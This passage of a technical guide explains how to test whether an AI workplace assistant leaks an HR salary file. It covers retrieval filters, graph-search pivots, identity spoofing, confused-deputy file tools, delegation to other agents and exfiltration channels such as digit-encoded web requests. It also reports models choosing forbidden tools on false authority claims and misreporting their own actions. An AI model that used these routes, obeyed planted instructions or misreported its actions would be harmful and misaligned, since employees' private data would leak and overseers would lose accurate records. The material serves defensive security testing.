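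This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 91 records were a random sample, finding no such swaps is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The share of real leaks that the judge misses matters more for a negative-access test, and how precisely the records can measure it depends on how many were successful attacks. If only 20 were, the judge could miss up to 14% of successful attacks in the long run and still plausibly get a perfect score. The attacks also covered harms other than disclosure, such as misinformation, so the result may not apply to disguised salary figures.

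A team can measure its judge's accuracy by running it on a few hundred labeled replies, some clean and some containing the canary in rounded, translated or hinted form. A canary in Ben's answer is a leak even if the judge marks the answer as clean.

### A worked set of results

Suppose the testers try five paths. The HR chat archive has its own index, and the developers believe their new filter covers it. The table shows what each person received, and whether a canary entered Ben's context in the new build. For the "check off" column, the testers removed the check that should protect each path.

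| Path | Ana, old build | Ana, new build | Ben, old build | Ben, new build | Ben, new build, check off | Canary in Ben's context, new build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Salary | Salary | Salary | "No documents found" | Salary | No |
| Cached answers | Salary | Salary | Salary | "No documents found" | Salary | No |
| File tool | Salary | Salary | Salary | Salary | No check exists | Yes |
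| Memory | Salary | Salary | Salary | Salary | No check exists | Yes |
| Chat archive | Salary | Salary | Salary | Polite refusal | Polite refusal | Yes |

The document search result is good evidence for the fix. Ana can still retrieve the salary. Ben could retrieve it before the fix, no longer can, and can again when the filter is off. The trace also shows that nothing reached Ben's context with the filter on.

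The cache also passes, but for this test the testers had to remove the check that keeps each user's saved answers separate. If they had removed the search filter instead, Ben would have received £163,900 from the index. A table that recorded only "salary" would have hidden this mistake, but the canary would have shown that the figure didn't come from the cache.

The file tool and the memory both leak, so the developers' claim is false. Ben got one canary, £241,200, through the file tool, which needs a permission check. He got the other, £214,300, from his own saved notes, which the developers need to delete or start checking.

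The chat archive passes misleadingly, because the filter never covered that index. Judging by the replies alone, the fix works: Ben got the salary before it and gets a refusal now, while Ana is unaffected. But the trace shows £132,500 in Ben's context, and removing the filter makes no difference. He gets a refusal because the same release added a line to the archive search telling the model not to discuss pay outside HR, and the model happened to follow it. The developers therefore have an enforced fix on the other index and an unplanned behavioural fix on the archive.

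Each cell in the table comes from a single run. That is reasonable for the search filter, but the archive's refusal needs repeated attempts, and how many is a statistical question.

### What to record and when to test again

A result applies to the system that produced it, so the testers should record the versions of the model, instructions, index, access policy and each tool. They should also save Ben's and Ana's group memberships, the canaries, the faults they introduced and the raw traces. If a leak appears six months later, the developers can use these records to work out what changed.

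The model version can be hard to identify when another company hosts the model, because the provider may change the model without changing its name. A draft chapter of OWASP's security standard for AI, *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, calls for logs that record the exact model identifier the provider returned, or note that it returned none. When the provider's model, version or routing changes, the chapter also calls for a new security evaluation before high-risk use continues.

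A new model or an edit to the assistant's instructions requires rerunning every test that depends on the model's behaviour. In the example, either change could cause the chat archive to start leaking. Tests that call the search filter directly don't involve the model, so their results remain valid.

Testers need to rerun the retrieval tests whenever the index is rebuilt, even if no document has changed. AppSec Labs notes that restricted text commonly reaches the wrong context because indexing has separated passages from their permission data. A new connector, such as one to the company's email, adds an access path, so besides rerunning the tests, testers have to add it to their list and plant another canary.

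After a policy edit, the tester should repeat Ana's runs as well as Ben's, since the edit may have locked her out. Permission changes can also take effect late. According to AWS, its managed document search copies permission lists from the Confluence wiki at each crawl and uses those copies when someone asks a question, so a list can be out of date until the next crawl. If HR removes someone's access, the tester should try that person's login immediately and again after the next crawl.

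Teams should also run some tests on the live system, which may differ from the test environment. The Cloud Security Alliance, in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), asks auditors to confirm that someone verified each fix after deployment (A&A-06) and that teams revalidate their controls when they review security baselines, at least once a year or after significant changes (AIS-02). The filter should stay on in production, but teams can still run a small version of the test with two test accounts and one harmless file that only HR may read.

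### What published guidance requires

Version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements. Chapter 5 covers access control and identity, chapter 8 memory and vector databases, chapter 9 agents, and chapter 10 the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. The salary assistant should aim for at least level 2, which is meant for systems that handle sensitive data.

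Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, in the chapter on agents, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This states the control, and a separate wiki gives a verification approach for each requirement. An auditor could confirm the rotation from configuration settings and dates, but a credential that changes every week may still let Ben open the salary file. A draft of the standard's preface allows verification by inspection or audit as well as testing, so an application could meet a requirement without anyone having tried the forbidden access.

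The draft *AI Security Controls Inventory* includes other controls that are closer to Ben's case: passing the user's identity along when one agent delegates to another (9.6.2), policy enforcement that the model's output cannot bypass (9.6.4), and access control on each tool call (10.2.7). It gives only short names for these, without test procedures. The scripted tool calls that test an enforced fix would also test 9.6.4. Testers should give the version when citing these numbers, because the draft lists credential rotation as 9.4.4 rather than C9.4.3.

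OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for sensitive data leaks (AITG-APP-03), the limits of agents' behaviour (AITG-APP-06), data exfiltration at runtime (AITG-DAT-02) and violations of plugin boundaries (AITG-INF-03). All four apply to Ben's case, since the salary could leave in a reply, a tool call, outbound traffic or a plugin's response. A tester who uses the same accounts, file and canaries throughout can combine the results as evidence for one claim. The Cloud Security Alliance also asks auditors to confirm that security tests cover data exfiltration through model output (AIS-05).

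FINOS's Common Cloud Controls state the retrieval requirement most directly. *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* requires retrieval to enforce the source data's access controls for the person asking (CCC.MARefArc.CN22.AR01). The application must also filter embeddings and retrieved context by that person's entitlements before the model receives them (CCC.MARefArc.CN22.AR02). Neither requirement includes a test procedure, but a tester can check the second in the retrieval trace. The vector-store controls also say that clients should not receive raw embeddings (CCC.Vector.CN08). A tester can check this by calling the index directly and examining the response.

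FINOS specifies a negative-access test for data warehouses in CCC.DataWar.CN03.AR01. The tester queries rows that the user should not have access to and verifies that the warehouse denies access or returns no data. The test does not require a positive control, so a query against an empty table would pass. Running the same query while logged in as Ana would expose the problem.

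## Tests of the retrieval path

The developers put their filter in the document search, so testing the search is the most direct way to check the fix. Most of these tests call the search service as Ben, without calling the model.

### How an index loses permissions

The document store keeps the salary file with a list of the people who may open it. The assistant searches a separate index of passages and their embeddings. If the software splits the salary file into twelve passages without copying the HR-only rule onto each one, the search has no rule to apply and ranks the passages only by how well they match the question.

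Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They define secure retrieval as a set of documents that meet two conditions:

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

Here $D$ is the collection, $q$ the question, $u$ the user, $\theta$ the minimum relevance and $P$ the access policy. An ordinary index checks only relevance. When Arceo and Narsing searched a shared index that way, 98–100% of their probes returned another tenant's data (a tenant is a customer or department on the same system).

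AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* compares the assistant with an ordinary search engine, which returns links. When Ben clicks a link, the document store checks whether he may open the document. The assistant passes the text itself to the model, so the store never runs that check. Copying permissions into the index helps, but the copies can go out of date between updates. AWS adds that a person may belong to hundreds of groups, which makes an accurate filter hard to write.

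### Filtering before search, after search or at the source

Developers can check permissions at three points, and each needs its own assertion.

| Where the check runs | What the application does | What must be true for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before search | Works out which documents Ben may open and searches only those | Removing the salary file from the index changes nothing in his results, including their order, scores and number |
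| After search | Ranks every passage, then drops those Ben may not open | The unfiltered list contains the salary file, the filtered list does not, and only the filter receives the unfiltered list |
| At the source | Looks up Ben's current permission in the document store for each passage found | If HR changes a permission in the store and nobody touches the index, the next search follows the new permission |

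The guide for OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, describes filtering after search as the most common approach. It recommends filtering before search for people who can open relatively few documents, because the application has to send the whole list of permitted documents with the query. For filtering after search, it suggests fetching two to three times as many candidates as the application needs. If Ben may open only one in ten of the matching documents and the assistant needs five passages, fetching fifteen candidates might leave him with only one or two. Arceo and Narsing warn that filtering after search keeps forbidden text out but loses more permitted text as the collection grows. Ben's positive control should therefore be an engineering document in an index crowded with HR material on the same topic.

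The unfiltered list has to contain the salary file because otherwise the filter had nothing to remove.

In AWS's example, a check at the source catches something that a filter on confidentiality labels misses. Bob, a salesman on Project A, asks about the status of his project. The filter removes Project B, which is labelled "highly confidential", but lets through Project C, which is labelled "confidential" and which Bob has no right to see. The filter works as written, but its rule is too coarse. The application then compares each passage's location with the folders Bob may open, and removes Project C.

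Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to filter after retrieval. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for this kind of application, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. The meaning of "exposed" matters here, because a passage that stops at the filter has reached the application's code but not the model. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), an experiment on assistants' saved notes, one design filtered after the search and let no forbidden note reach the model's context in any of its runs, so correct code can evidently keep the text out in either order.

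The order matters more for what a user can learn without receiving the text. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied widely used databases that run a query over all the data and then remove private results. The filters never returned a forbidden record, but other signals leaked private data. In PostgreSQL, response times let them reconstruct entire hidden records. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, ranking scores let them recover words, and in some cases approximate text, from hidden documents. They conclude that filtering after the search is fundamentally flawed when users can run rich queries, such as searches by range or by the first letters of a word. Ben has much more scope for such attacks if he can call the search service himself than if he can only type questions into the assistant.

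Their result also qualifies the common recommendation to let the database enforce permissions. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated 1,000 queries. Filtering in application code leaked in two (0.2%), while row-level filtering in PostgreSQL leaked in none. They describe leakage through the database as "not possible", but they counted only returned documents, not what someone could infer from response times. They also modelled the application bugs, so 0.2% is weak evidence of how often real filters fail.

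The figure is still useful for planning a test. If a bug shows up in two of every thousand queries, a hundred random queries have about an 82% chance of missing it ($0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$), and a tester would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who guesses the trigger needs only one query, so varying the form of the query, for instance by combining a date range with a department, is better than sending hundreds of similar questions.

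### Querying the retriever as Ben

The tester starts by listing the documents Ben may open, which we can call $A(\text{Ben})$. This list must come from the document store. If the tester takes it from the index, an error in the index's copied permissions will appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The tester then calls the search service with Ben's login and checks that

$$R_k(\text{Ben}, q) \setminus A(\text{Ben}) = \varnothing$$

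for every query $q$ in the test. $R_k$ is the set of documents behind the $k$ passages returned, and the formula says that none of them lies outside Ben's list.

The best queries are sentences copied from the salary file, without the canaries, because nothing should match the file more closely. The tester can add ordinary questions about pay and a few random strings, which can also retrieve passages. $k$ should be as high as the service allows. If the assistant normally uses five passages, a test at that setting would miss a salary passage ranked eighth, which would appear if a developer later raised the setting to ten. When Ana runs the same queries, the salary file should appear at or near the top.

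A pass applies only to this index and to the query routes and times the tester tried. It does not cover a file tool that opens the document store without searching, or a copy outside the system, such as a spreadsheet someone exported last year.

Some designs check permissions twice. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, describes a protocol that checks them again just before retrieved text enters the model's input. In such designs, the tester should test each check with the other switched off, because a working second check can hide a broken first one.

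### Where the filter gets Ben's identity

A correct filter is no use if Ben can choose whose permissions it applies. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, shows the problem clearly. According to AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases*, the application sends the user's email address with each search, in a field called `userContext`. Bedrock returns the documents that this user may open, but leaves it to the application to verify who the user is. ("ACL" stands for access control list, the list of people who may open a document.)

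A search that names Ana therefore gets Ana's results, whoever wrote the request. There is little point in testing whether Bedrock rejects a false address. The tester needs to find out whether Ben can get a false address as far as Bedrock. Logged in as Ben, the tester captures the request that his browser sends to the assistant and changes it in several ways:

- puts Ana's address in place of Ben's
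- sends the identity field twice, once with each address
- adds an identity field if the request had none
- removes the field altogether

The server should ignore all of this and take the address from Ben's session, so every version should return his usual results. The tester should also try calling Bedrock with Ben's own credentials, which should fail.

Bedrock's handling of a missing address needs a separate server-side test. If the application sends no `userContext`, sources with access lists switched on return nothing, but sources without them still return results, and one knowledge base can contain both kinds. If someone connected the HR chat archive without access lists, Ben would receive its passages whether or not the application identified him correctly. One passing test of the knowledge base therefore doesn't cover every source in it.

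Arceo and Narsing describe how a modified client can also skip the filter in applications that run the loop of searching and calling the model on the user's own machine. A related mistake is to let the model write the filter as part of its search request. Ben could then try to change the filter through his prompt, so his identity should never be an argument that the model can set.

### Every query route

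An index may use different code for each kind of search it supports. Vector search finds passages with similar meaning, keyword search finds matching words, and hybrid search usually merges the two lists of results. A developer may have filtered the vector results but forgotten to filter the keyword results before the merge. The tester should repeat Ben's queries with vector search and keyword search separately, then with hybrid search, using Ana's run as the control each time.

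Keyword search is also the hardest to reconcile with the strict assertion for filtering before search, because its scores commonly depend on how rare a word is across the whole collection. If forty hidden documents mention redundancy, removing them could change the score of the one document on redundancy that Ben is allowed to read. The company has to decide whether its claim covers this effect. Not showing scores to users removes the most direct way to detect it.

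#### Leaks across a graph

Graph search adds a step after the first results come back. Indexing software picks out names and other details from every passage and links each one to all the passages that mention it. Suppose the engineering handbook names Maren Oduvale as the person to call about broken lights. Ben asks about the lights, and the vector search correctly returns the handbook page. The graph step then follows the links from that page to Maren's name and on to every other passage that mentions her, including her row in the salary file. That row enters the context unless the code checks Ben's permission again.

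Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists the paper among access-control defences because it also proposes a fix. The main experiment used an invented archive of 1,000 documents split among four tenants (engineering, finance, HR and security). The test user was an engineer with clearance for ordinary internal documents. The vector search filtered by tenant and returned ten passages, which the graph step expanded to about 110 items. Thornton then repeated the test on emails from the energy company Enron, with departments as tenants, and on US company filings, with industry sectors as tenants.

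| Collection | Queries | Leaked with vector search only | Leaked with graph step | Leaked with a permission check on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, 1,000 documents | 350 | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Enron, 50,000 emails | 200 | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| Company filings, 887 sections | 200 | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

The 350 queries on the invented archive were ordinary work questions, with no attack involved. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items in the context were forbidden. The paper describes half the Enron queries as adversarial in one place and all of them as benign in another.

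All the leaks took exactly two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared detail and then to a forbidden passage. People's names were the most common recognised link, appearing in 31% of the leaking ordinary queries. About half of those queries leaked only through links that Thornton had not planned, as the indexing software had also linked passages through details such as dates and sums of money. In the salary assistant, an open budget that mentions £85,000 could lead to a salary row with the same figure.

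These percentages count queries that put something forbidden in the context, whether or not the model repeated it. In a follow-up with three commercial models, Thornton's measure of leaked details appearing in answers was at most 0.32. But an enforced fix has already failed if a forbidden passage reaches the context, even if the model doesn't repeat it.

The zeros in the last column are limited evidence, because a correctly coded version of Thornton's check had to score zero. The check removes any item whose tenant or sensitivity label bars the user from seeing it, and the leak count uses the same labels and nearly the same rule. The check also removes all the shared names from the context, because they carry no tenant label. Thornton accepts the criticism that this amounts to disabling the graph's links between documents, and leaves a finer check to future work. The experiment does show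 that developers can close the gap with little delay, since the check added less than a millisecond.

The scores also depend on correct labels. Thornton reports no leaks when up to 5% of sensitivity labels were wrong, but attributes this to the tenant labels, which stayed correct. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton as showing that such defences remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are corrupted, which doesn't match Thornton's result at 5%.

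In one of Thornton's side experiments, the leaks disappeared even without a permission check when the graph step could add no more than 25 items. A test run with a small limit would therefore pass, but the leak would return as soon as someone raised the limit to get fuller answers. Ben's graph queries should run with limits at least as high as those in production, and preferably with the highest the software accepts.

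### Missing and malformed permissions

If a passage has no access list, a filter that drops only passages whose lists exclude Ben will let it through, whereas a filter that keeps only passages whose lists include him will drop it.

The two versions differ only on badly labelled documents, so the tester should index several kinds, each with its own canary, and check that Ben receives none of the canaries. One document has no access list, one has an empty list, one lists a group that no longer exists, and one both allows and denies Ben access. The last is a long document with the access list only in its first passage, which tests whether the splitting software copies permissions to the other passages.

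Tests should also cover folder names. AWS's sample code checks whether a passage's location begins with the path of a folder the user may open. Its paths end in a slash, but if an administrator grants Ben `/projects/pay` without one, the check would also accept `/projects/payroll`. Placing a canary in a folder with a similar name will reveal this mistake.

When a source has access lists switched on, Bedrock denies access to any user who appears on both the allow list and the deny list. It also withholds any document that has no list from everyone, even if the document is public. The usual positive control is therefore impossible for an unlabelled document, since Ana can't retrieve it either. The tester needs other evidence that the document reached the index, such as the indexing log.

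Some systems instead use a model to infer who should see what. Liu and colleagues describe one that filters by the user's inferred role. Over 389 queries, it had an F1 score (which reflects both missed and mistaken detections) of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93–0.94. Another system, which detects confidential material, found only 74.35% of it when users left project names out of their questions. Filters that rely on a model's inference are behavioural fixes even though they are part of the search, so Ben's queries should include some that describe the file's contents without naming anything in it.

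### Summaries, memories and deleted passages

Many applications index text that they have generated from other documents. Suppose an overnight job writes a digest that covers both the salary file and the canteen menu. Only people who may open both should receive it. In general, if $S(c)$ is the set of sources behind a derived copy $c$, the people who may see the copy should satisfy

$$A(c) \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in S(c)} A(d)$$

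unless someone has deliberately approved a wider release, as with the open budget. The job may instead give the digest the permissions of the folder where it saves the text. To find out, the tester plants a canary in the salary file, lets every overnight job run, and searches for the canary as Ben. The tester then deletes the file and searches again, since a digest can outlive its source. Cached answers need the same treatment, with Ana asking first.

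Graph indexes create derived copies even if nobody asks for a summary, because the software writes a short description of each name and relationship. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports attacks that prompted such systems to list what they had retrieved. One system leaked 72.8% of the relationships in a healthcare collection, and most of the text it repeated word for word came from the generated descriptions, not the source documents. The attacks did not test a permission filter, but they show that filtering only the original passages would leave much of the information unprotected. Generated descriptions therefore need their own access lists, including one of Maren that says "facilities coordinator, paid £241,200".

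*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* reports the largest of these measurements, which compared ways of choosing notes from saved memory for a model's context. A search that ignored permissions put forbidden notes into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000. The zero again follows from the design, so it is mainly evidence that the code matches the design. The tests also caught 71 deliberately broken variants of an earlier version of the code, which is better evidence that they could find a fault. Checking permissions first also raised recall, the share of relevant permitted notes that the search found, by 0.298 over the search that ignored permissions, probably because forbidden notes no longer took up places.

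Deleting a passage may not remove it either, because some indexes mark a deleted embedding as unavailable but keep it in storage. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers could still reconstruct text from such embeddings until someone rebuilt the index. Ben's ordinary search would return nothing, so to cover this route a tester has to inspect the stored index or a backup of it. The same experiments show why testers need a positive control. On clinical notes, the reconstruction tool scored 0.009 out of 1 for overlap with the original text when no defence was in place, so a low score with the defence on would have reflected a weak tool.

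### Timing the loss of access

So far Ben has never had permission to read the file. Losing permission needs a separate test because the old permission can persist in the index, a cache or an open session. The tester adds Ben's test account to the HR group, confirms that he can retrieve the canary, removes him from the group and starts a timer.

According to AWS, permission changes in Bedrock typically take effect within a few minutes, but Bedrock may cache credentials from an outside identity provider, such as a company login service, for up to an hour. Access may continue until that cache refreshes. Ben's successful search just before his removal serves as a positive control and also makes it likely that the cache holds his old credentials. If he hadn't used the system all day, the cache might be empty, and the test would then show access ending much sooner than it could for a real user.

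If the cache stores Ben's credentials one minute before his removal, they could last until minute 59. The documentation doesn't specify whether the two delays can add up. If the cache refreshed at minute 3, before the permission change had spread, it might keep the old state until minute 63. A sensible schedule is to test at minutes 1, 5, 15, 30, 58, 70 and 90. Ben may still get the canary in the first five tests without contradicting AWS's documentation, but a canary at minute 70 or 90 needs investigating. The last test is included because "typically within a few minutes" is not a guaranteed maximum.

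If the tester runs only the test at minute 90 and it passes, Ben's access ended at some point in the previous 90 minutes. He could still have downloaded every salary at minute 5. Earlier tests narrow the range. If he gets the canary at minute 30 but not at minute 58, his access ended between those tests, as long as it didn't lapse and return.

Repeated searches can affect the measurement, since a search might refresh the cache or extend its life. Using a separate account for each measurement time avoids this. Each account searches once before its removal and once afterward, at its assigned minute.

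The company also has to decide how long a delay it will accept, which the original claim about Ben did not specify. An hour may be fine when someone changes teams, but it is harder to accept when an employee dismissed at noon could keep searching the pay records until nearly one o'clock.

Checking at the source shortens the delay but may not remove it. In AWS's example, the application fetches a list of the folders Bob may open and reuses it until it requests a new list or his token expires. The sample token lasts ten minutes. A tester should keep the old session open after the removal, because logging in again would fetch a new list and hide the delay. The tester should also keep the conversation open, because Arceo and Narsing point out that passages from earlier turns can stay in the context without a new permission check. Ben could lose access to the file and still ask the assistant to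 repeat what it found ten minutes ago.

### When a short list gives something away

A subtler leak may come from the number of results. According to Bedrock's documentation, when its real-time permission check withholds some results, it does not replace them with other documents, so the application may receive fewer than it requested. Suppose Ben asks for ten passages about the canteen and gets ten, then asks for ten about redundancy and gets six. A similarity search in a large index can nearly always find ten nearest passages, so the four missing ones suggest that the index holds something about redundancy that he isn't allowed to see.

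This possible leak is an inference from the documented behaviour, and neither AWS nor anyone else has reported it. A short list can have harmless causes, such as a minimum relevance score. If Bedrock uses its copied access lists to exclude most forbidden documents before ranking, those documents would leave no gap. Gaps would then appear mainly where the copied list still includes Ben but the source now denies him, so he would learn mainly about documents he had recently lost access to. Espiritu and Cash's attacks show that small signals can be combined to recover entire records, but they used response times and ranking scores in other systems, so they don't establish that the length of a Bedrock list reveals as much.

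To check a particular application, the tester can run the paired test, with the salary file missing from one copy, and compare the number of results. If the number differs, the list reveals that the file is present, and Ben may be able to see the difference in the sources displayed beside the assistant's answer. The test should cover both a file that Ben could never open and one that he has just lost access to.

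Fetching extra candidates, as OpenFGA suggests, makes gaps rarer. If the application fetches 30 candidates, filters them and shows ten, the list falls short only when the filter removes more than 20. This could still happen on a topic where nearly every document is confidential, such as redundancy plans or executive pay, so the tester should include a query on such a topic.

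## Tests of the tool path

The document search no longer returns the salary file to Ben, but the file tool still does when he asks for it by its number, 4471. The tool runs under the assistant's service account (an account that belongs to software instead of a person), which can read everything in the document store.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the name of this problem to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to it and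 let the compiler overwrite the records.

The compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. The file tool has the same flaw, because Ben chooses the file and the service account supplies the permission. Hardy considered making the compiler refuse certain file names, but the compiler would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. A file tool that refuses file number 4471 would likewise miss the next file HR creates.

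Tymshare's engineers added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. The equivalent fix here is for the tool to open files with Ben's permissions. Many services still don't work this way. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Alan Karp describes services that check who the user is and then fetch the data with their own credential, which must give access to any resource a user might name.

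Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong when they widened its permissions. Testers should therefore rerun the tool tests whenever the service account gains access to a new folder, even if no code has changed.

### How often tools lack a check

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited tools that return information from files, databases or search indexes. It checked whether they had fine-grained access control, meaning restrictions by document, row, field, user, role or tenant. Requiring a key to use the tool did not count.

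| Tools | Evidence | Number audited | No fine-grained control found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Documentation | 1,938 | 1,265 (65.3%) |
| Web interfaces (REST APIs) | Documentation | 1,695 | 976 (57.6%) |
| LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data | Documentation | 993 | 359 (36.2%) |
| Official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents | Code | 735 | 560 (76.2%) |

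Across the three groups judged by their documentation, the total was 2,600 of 4,626 tools (56.2%). Language models judged the tools, and the audit describes no human check of the results. A tool may also enforce permissions without documenting it. Even the code audit covered only the plugin, and the service behind it may have its own checks. The audit therefore shows how often the outcome may depend on whose credential the tool uses, but doesn't measure how many deployments leak.

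Zang and colleagues also tested a tool whose backend filtered records by the user's membership level. Their queries recovered no forbidden records across nine combinations of task and forbidden level. The same method recovered about 69% of the records that users were allowed to see, so ineffective queries do not explain the failure to recover forbidden ones.

### Calling each tool as Ben

In the central test, the tester calls each tool directly, without the model, under Ben's identity. The arguments can be anything the model could produce, which in practice means any text the tool's interface accepts. Testing through prompts covers far fewer cases because, as Zang and colleagues point out, a model rewrites a question into arguments and may drop details. Twenty wordings of Ben's question might therefore all produce the same call.

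The calls have to enter the application where it normally receives the model's output, in Ben's session. If the tester connects to the document store with Ben's password, the store denies access and the test passes without using the service account. If the tester runs the tool from a developer's laptop with the service credential, the tool returns the salary file even if the application has a working check.

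The arguments should include the salary file's number, the numbers on either side of it, and Ana's user number in any field that accepts a user number. The file can probably also be reached through its folder path, a sharing link, a shortcut, the number of an earlier version, or the address of its preview image. A tool that checks permissions by file number may skip the check when it receives a path. Testers should also try a path that starts in a permitted folder and leads out of it, such as `/projects/../hr/salaries.xlsx`.

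ZTAC, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow the request, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. A tester can find out whether a tool lacks this second check. Ben creates a shortcut to the canteen menu and asks the tool to open it. The tester pauses the tool after its permission check, points the shortcut at the salary file, and lets the tool continue.

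### Hidden tools and a measured 0%

Developers often show the model different tools for different users. Suppose Ana's assistant lists a payroll export tool and Ben's doesn't. If the server runs any tool that a request names, Ben's assistant could still call the export tool, for instance if a web page supplied the name. The tester should therefore call every tool on the server under Ben's login, including those his assistant doesn't list.

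In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how often models chose tools from a forbidden category under three arrangements. With no restriction, the model saw permitted and forbidden tools together. With a prompt allowlist, it saw the same tools plus an instruction naming the ones it could use. In the third, a proxy program between the model and the tools removed the forbidden tools from the list. Each model attempted 200 tasks that Uppala wrote to steer it towards a forbidden tool.

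| Model | No restriction | Prompt allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. On tasks like this one, where someone falsely claimed rank, Haiku chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time with no restriction and 22% of the time with the allowlist.

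The allowlist is a behavioural fix, and its effect varied widely between models. The results may overstate how often a model would misuse a tool in practice, because the experiment forced models to choose a tool every time. In a separate run where models could decline, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, with only the allowlist in place. However, those requests may have been less likely to prompt misuse than the original tasks.

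The proxy's 0% failure rate follows from the design. Uppala counted a failure when the model selected a forbidden tool, and the proxy left those tools off the model's list. The result is good evidence that the proxy produced the right list for these tasks. It is poor evidence about the proxy's other safeguard, a second permission check when a call arrives, because that check could have been broken without changing the score. A tester could check this safeguard by sending the proxy a call to a tool missing from the list.

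The 0% rate also doesn't reflect the arguments passed to a tool. Uppala's proxy allows or blocks calls by tool category, such as payments or analytics. If engineers may use the file tool, Ben can ask it for the salary file, and the measured rate stays at 0% because he used a permitted tool.

As a positive control, Uppala also ran 140 legitimate requests and found that the proxy denied none of the authorised calls the models attempted.

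### Passing the job to a second agent

Uppala's proxy does not defend against requests that pass to another agent with broader permissions. Suppose the salary assistant can delegate work to a reporting agent, which reads HR files to prepare monthly headcounts. Ben asks for a pay summary, the assistant forwards the request, and the reporting agent opens the salary file under its own account.

The tester can send the reporting agent the message that the assistant would send, first with Ben as the original user, then with no original user, and then with Ana falsely named. None of these requests should return a salary. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which a signed credential accompanies the job and limits it to particular operations, so that later agents cannot widen the permission. For such a design, the tester should also try to open the salary file with the credential from Ben's headcount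 request.

Zhou and Zhang also note that a delegated agent can continue working after the first agent's plan has changed. One test is to start a permitted job for Ben, remove his permission halfway through, and see whether the result still reaches him. Any job Ana has running on the same agent should finish normally.

### Chains of permitted steps

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to copy file 4471 into his team's shared folder and then opens the copy. The copy tool checks whether he may write to that folder, and the file tool checks whether he may read files in it. Both checks pass, but neither tool checks whether the salaries in the file may be copied there.

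The developers could make the copy tool check that Ben may read the original. This check would stop Ben's own request, but not a copy that Ana's assistant makes under her login after reading his hidden instruction. To block that copy, the developers need a rule about where salary data may go, in addition to rules about who may use each tool.

Testers can't try every sequence of tool calls, since twelve tools give 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 ordered triples before counting different arguments. It is more practical to draw a map. The tester marks every place that can hold data, draws an arrow for each tool that moves data, and looks for routes from the salary file to anywhere Ben can read. The map also includes tools that change permissions or create sharing links, since they can give Ben access to the original file without moving it. The tester then puts a canary in the file and runs every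 route found.

Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey check the call history and block forbidden combinations. They can only do this for calls they observe, so the tester should make the copy in one conversation and open it in another, or open it through the company's ordinary file browser. At least one of these designs assumes that the system decides on calls one at a time, so the tester should also try sending two calls at once.

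A chain may also have started before the fix. If Ben used the old build to schedule a weekly export of the salary file, the job may survive the upgrade and still run under the service account. The tester can create such a job in the old build, upgrade, and move the clock forward a week.

### Checking effects and outbound channels

After the copy step, the assistant might reply "Done", which doesn't contain the salary, or "I can't help with that", even though the tool call has already gone through. A mail tool can send a message and then time out, so the model reports a failure and may send the message again. Models also sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. The transcript can therefore omit an action that happened or include one that didn't.

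The tester should instead record the system's state before and after each attempt and compare the two. The comparison should cover files, permissions, sharing links, sent and queued messages, scheduled jobs and saved memory. After a forbidden request, the only differences should be log entries and an ordinary record of the conversation, and neither should contain a canary that Ben can read.

Data can also leave the system through images, links, web requests and messages, including email, calendar invitations and posts by automated accounts. An image usually loads by itself, but a link sends its data only when someone clicks it or a chat program fetches a preview. The tester should count a link containing a canary as a leak even if nobody clicks it. A web-browsing tool may send its requests from the application's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, so a recording of the user's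 browser traffic would not include them.

Searching outgoing addresses and messages for the canary catches most leaks through tool calls, but a model could send a salary by visiting one of ten harmless-looking pages for each digit. To detect that, the tester can repeat the paired test several times with the live model and compare the lists of outgoing requests.

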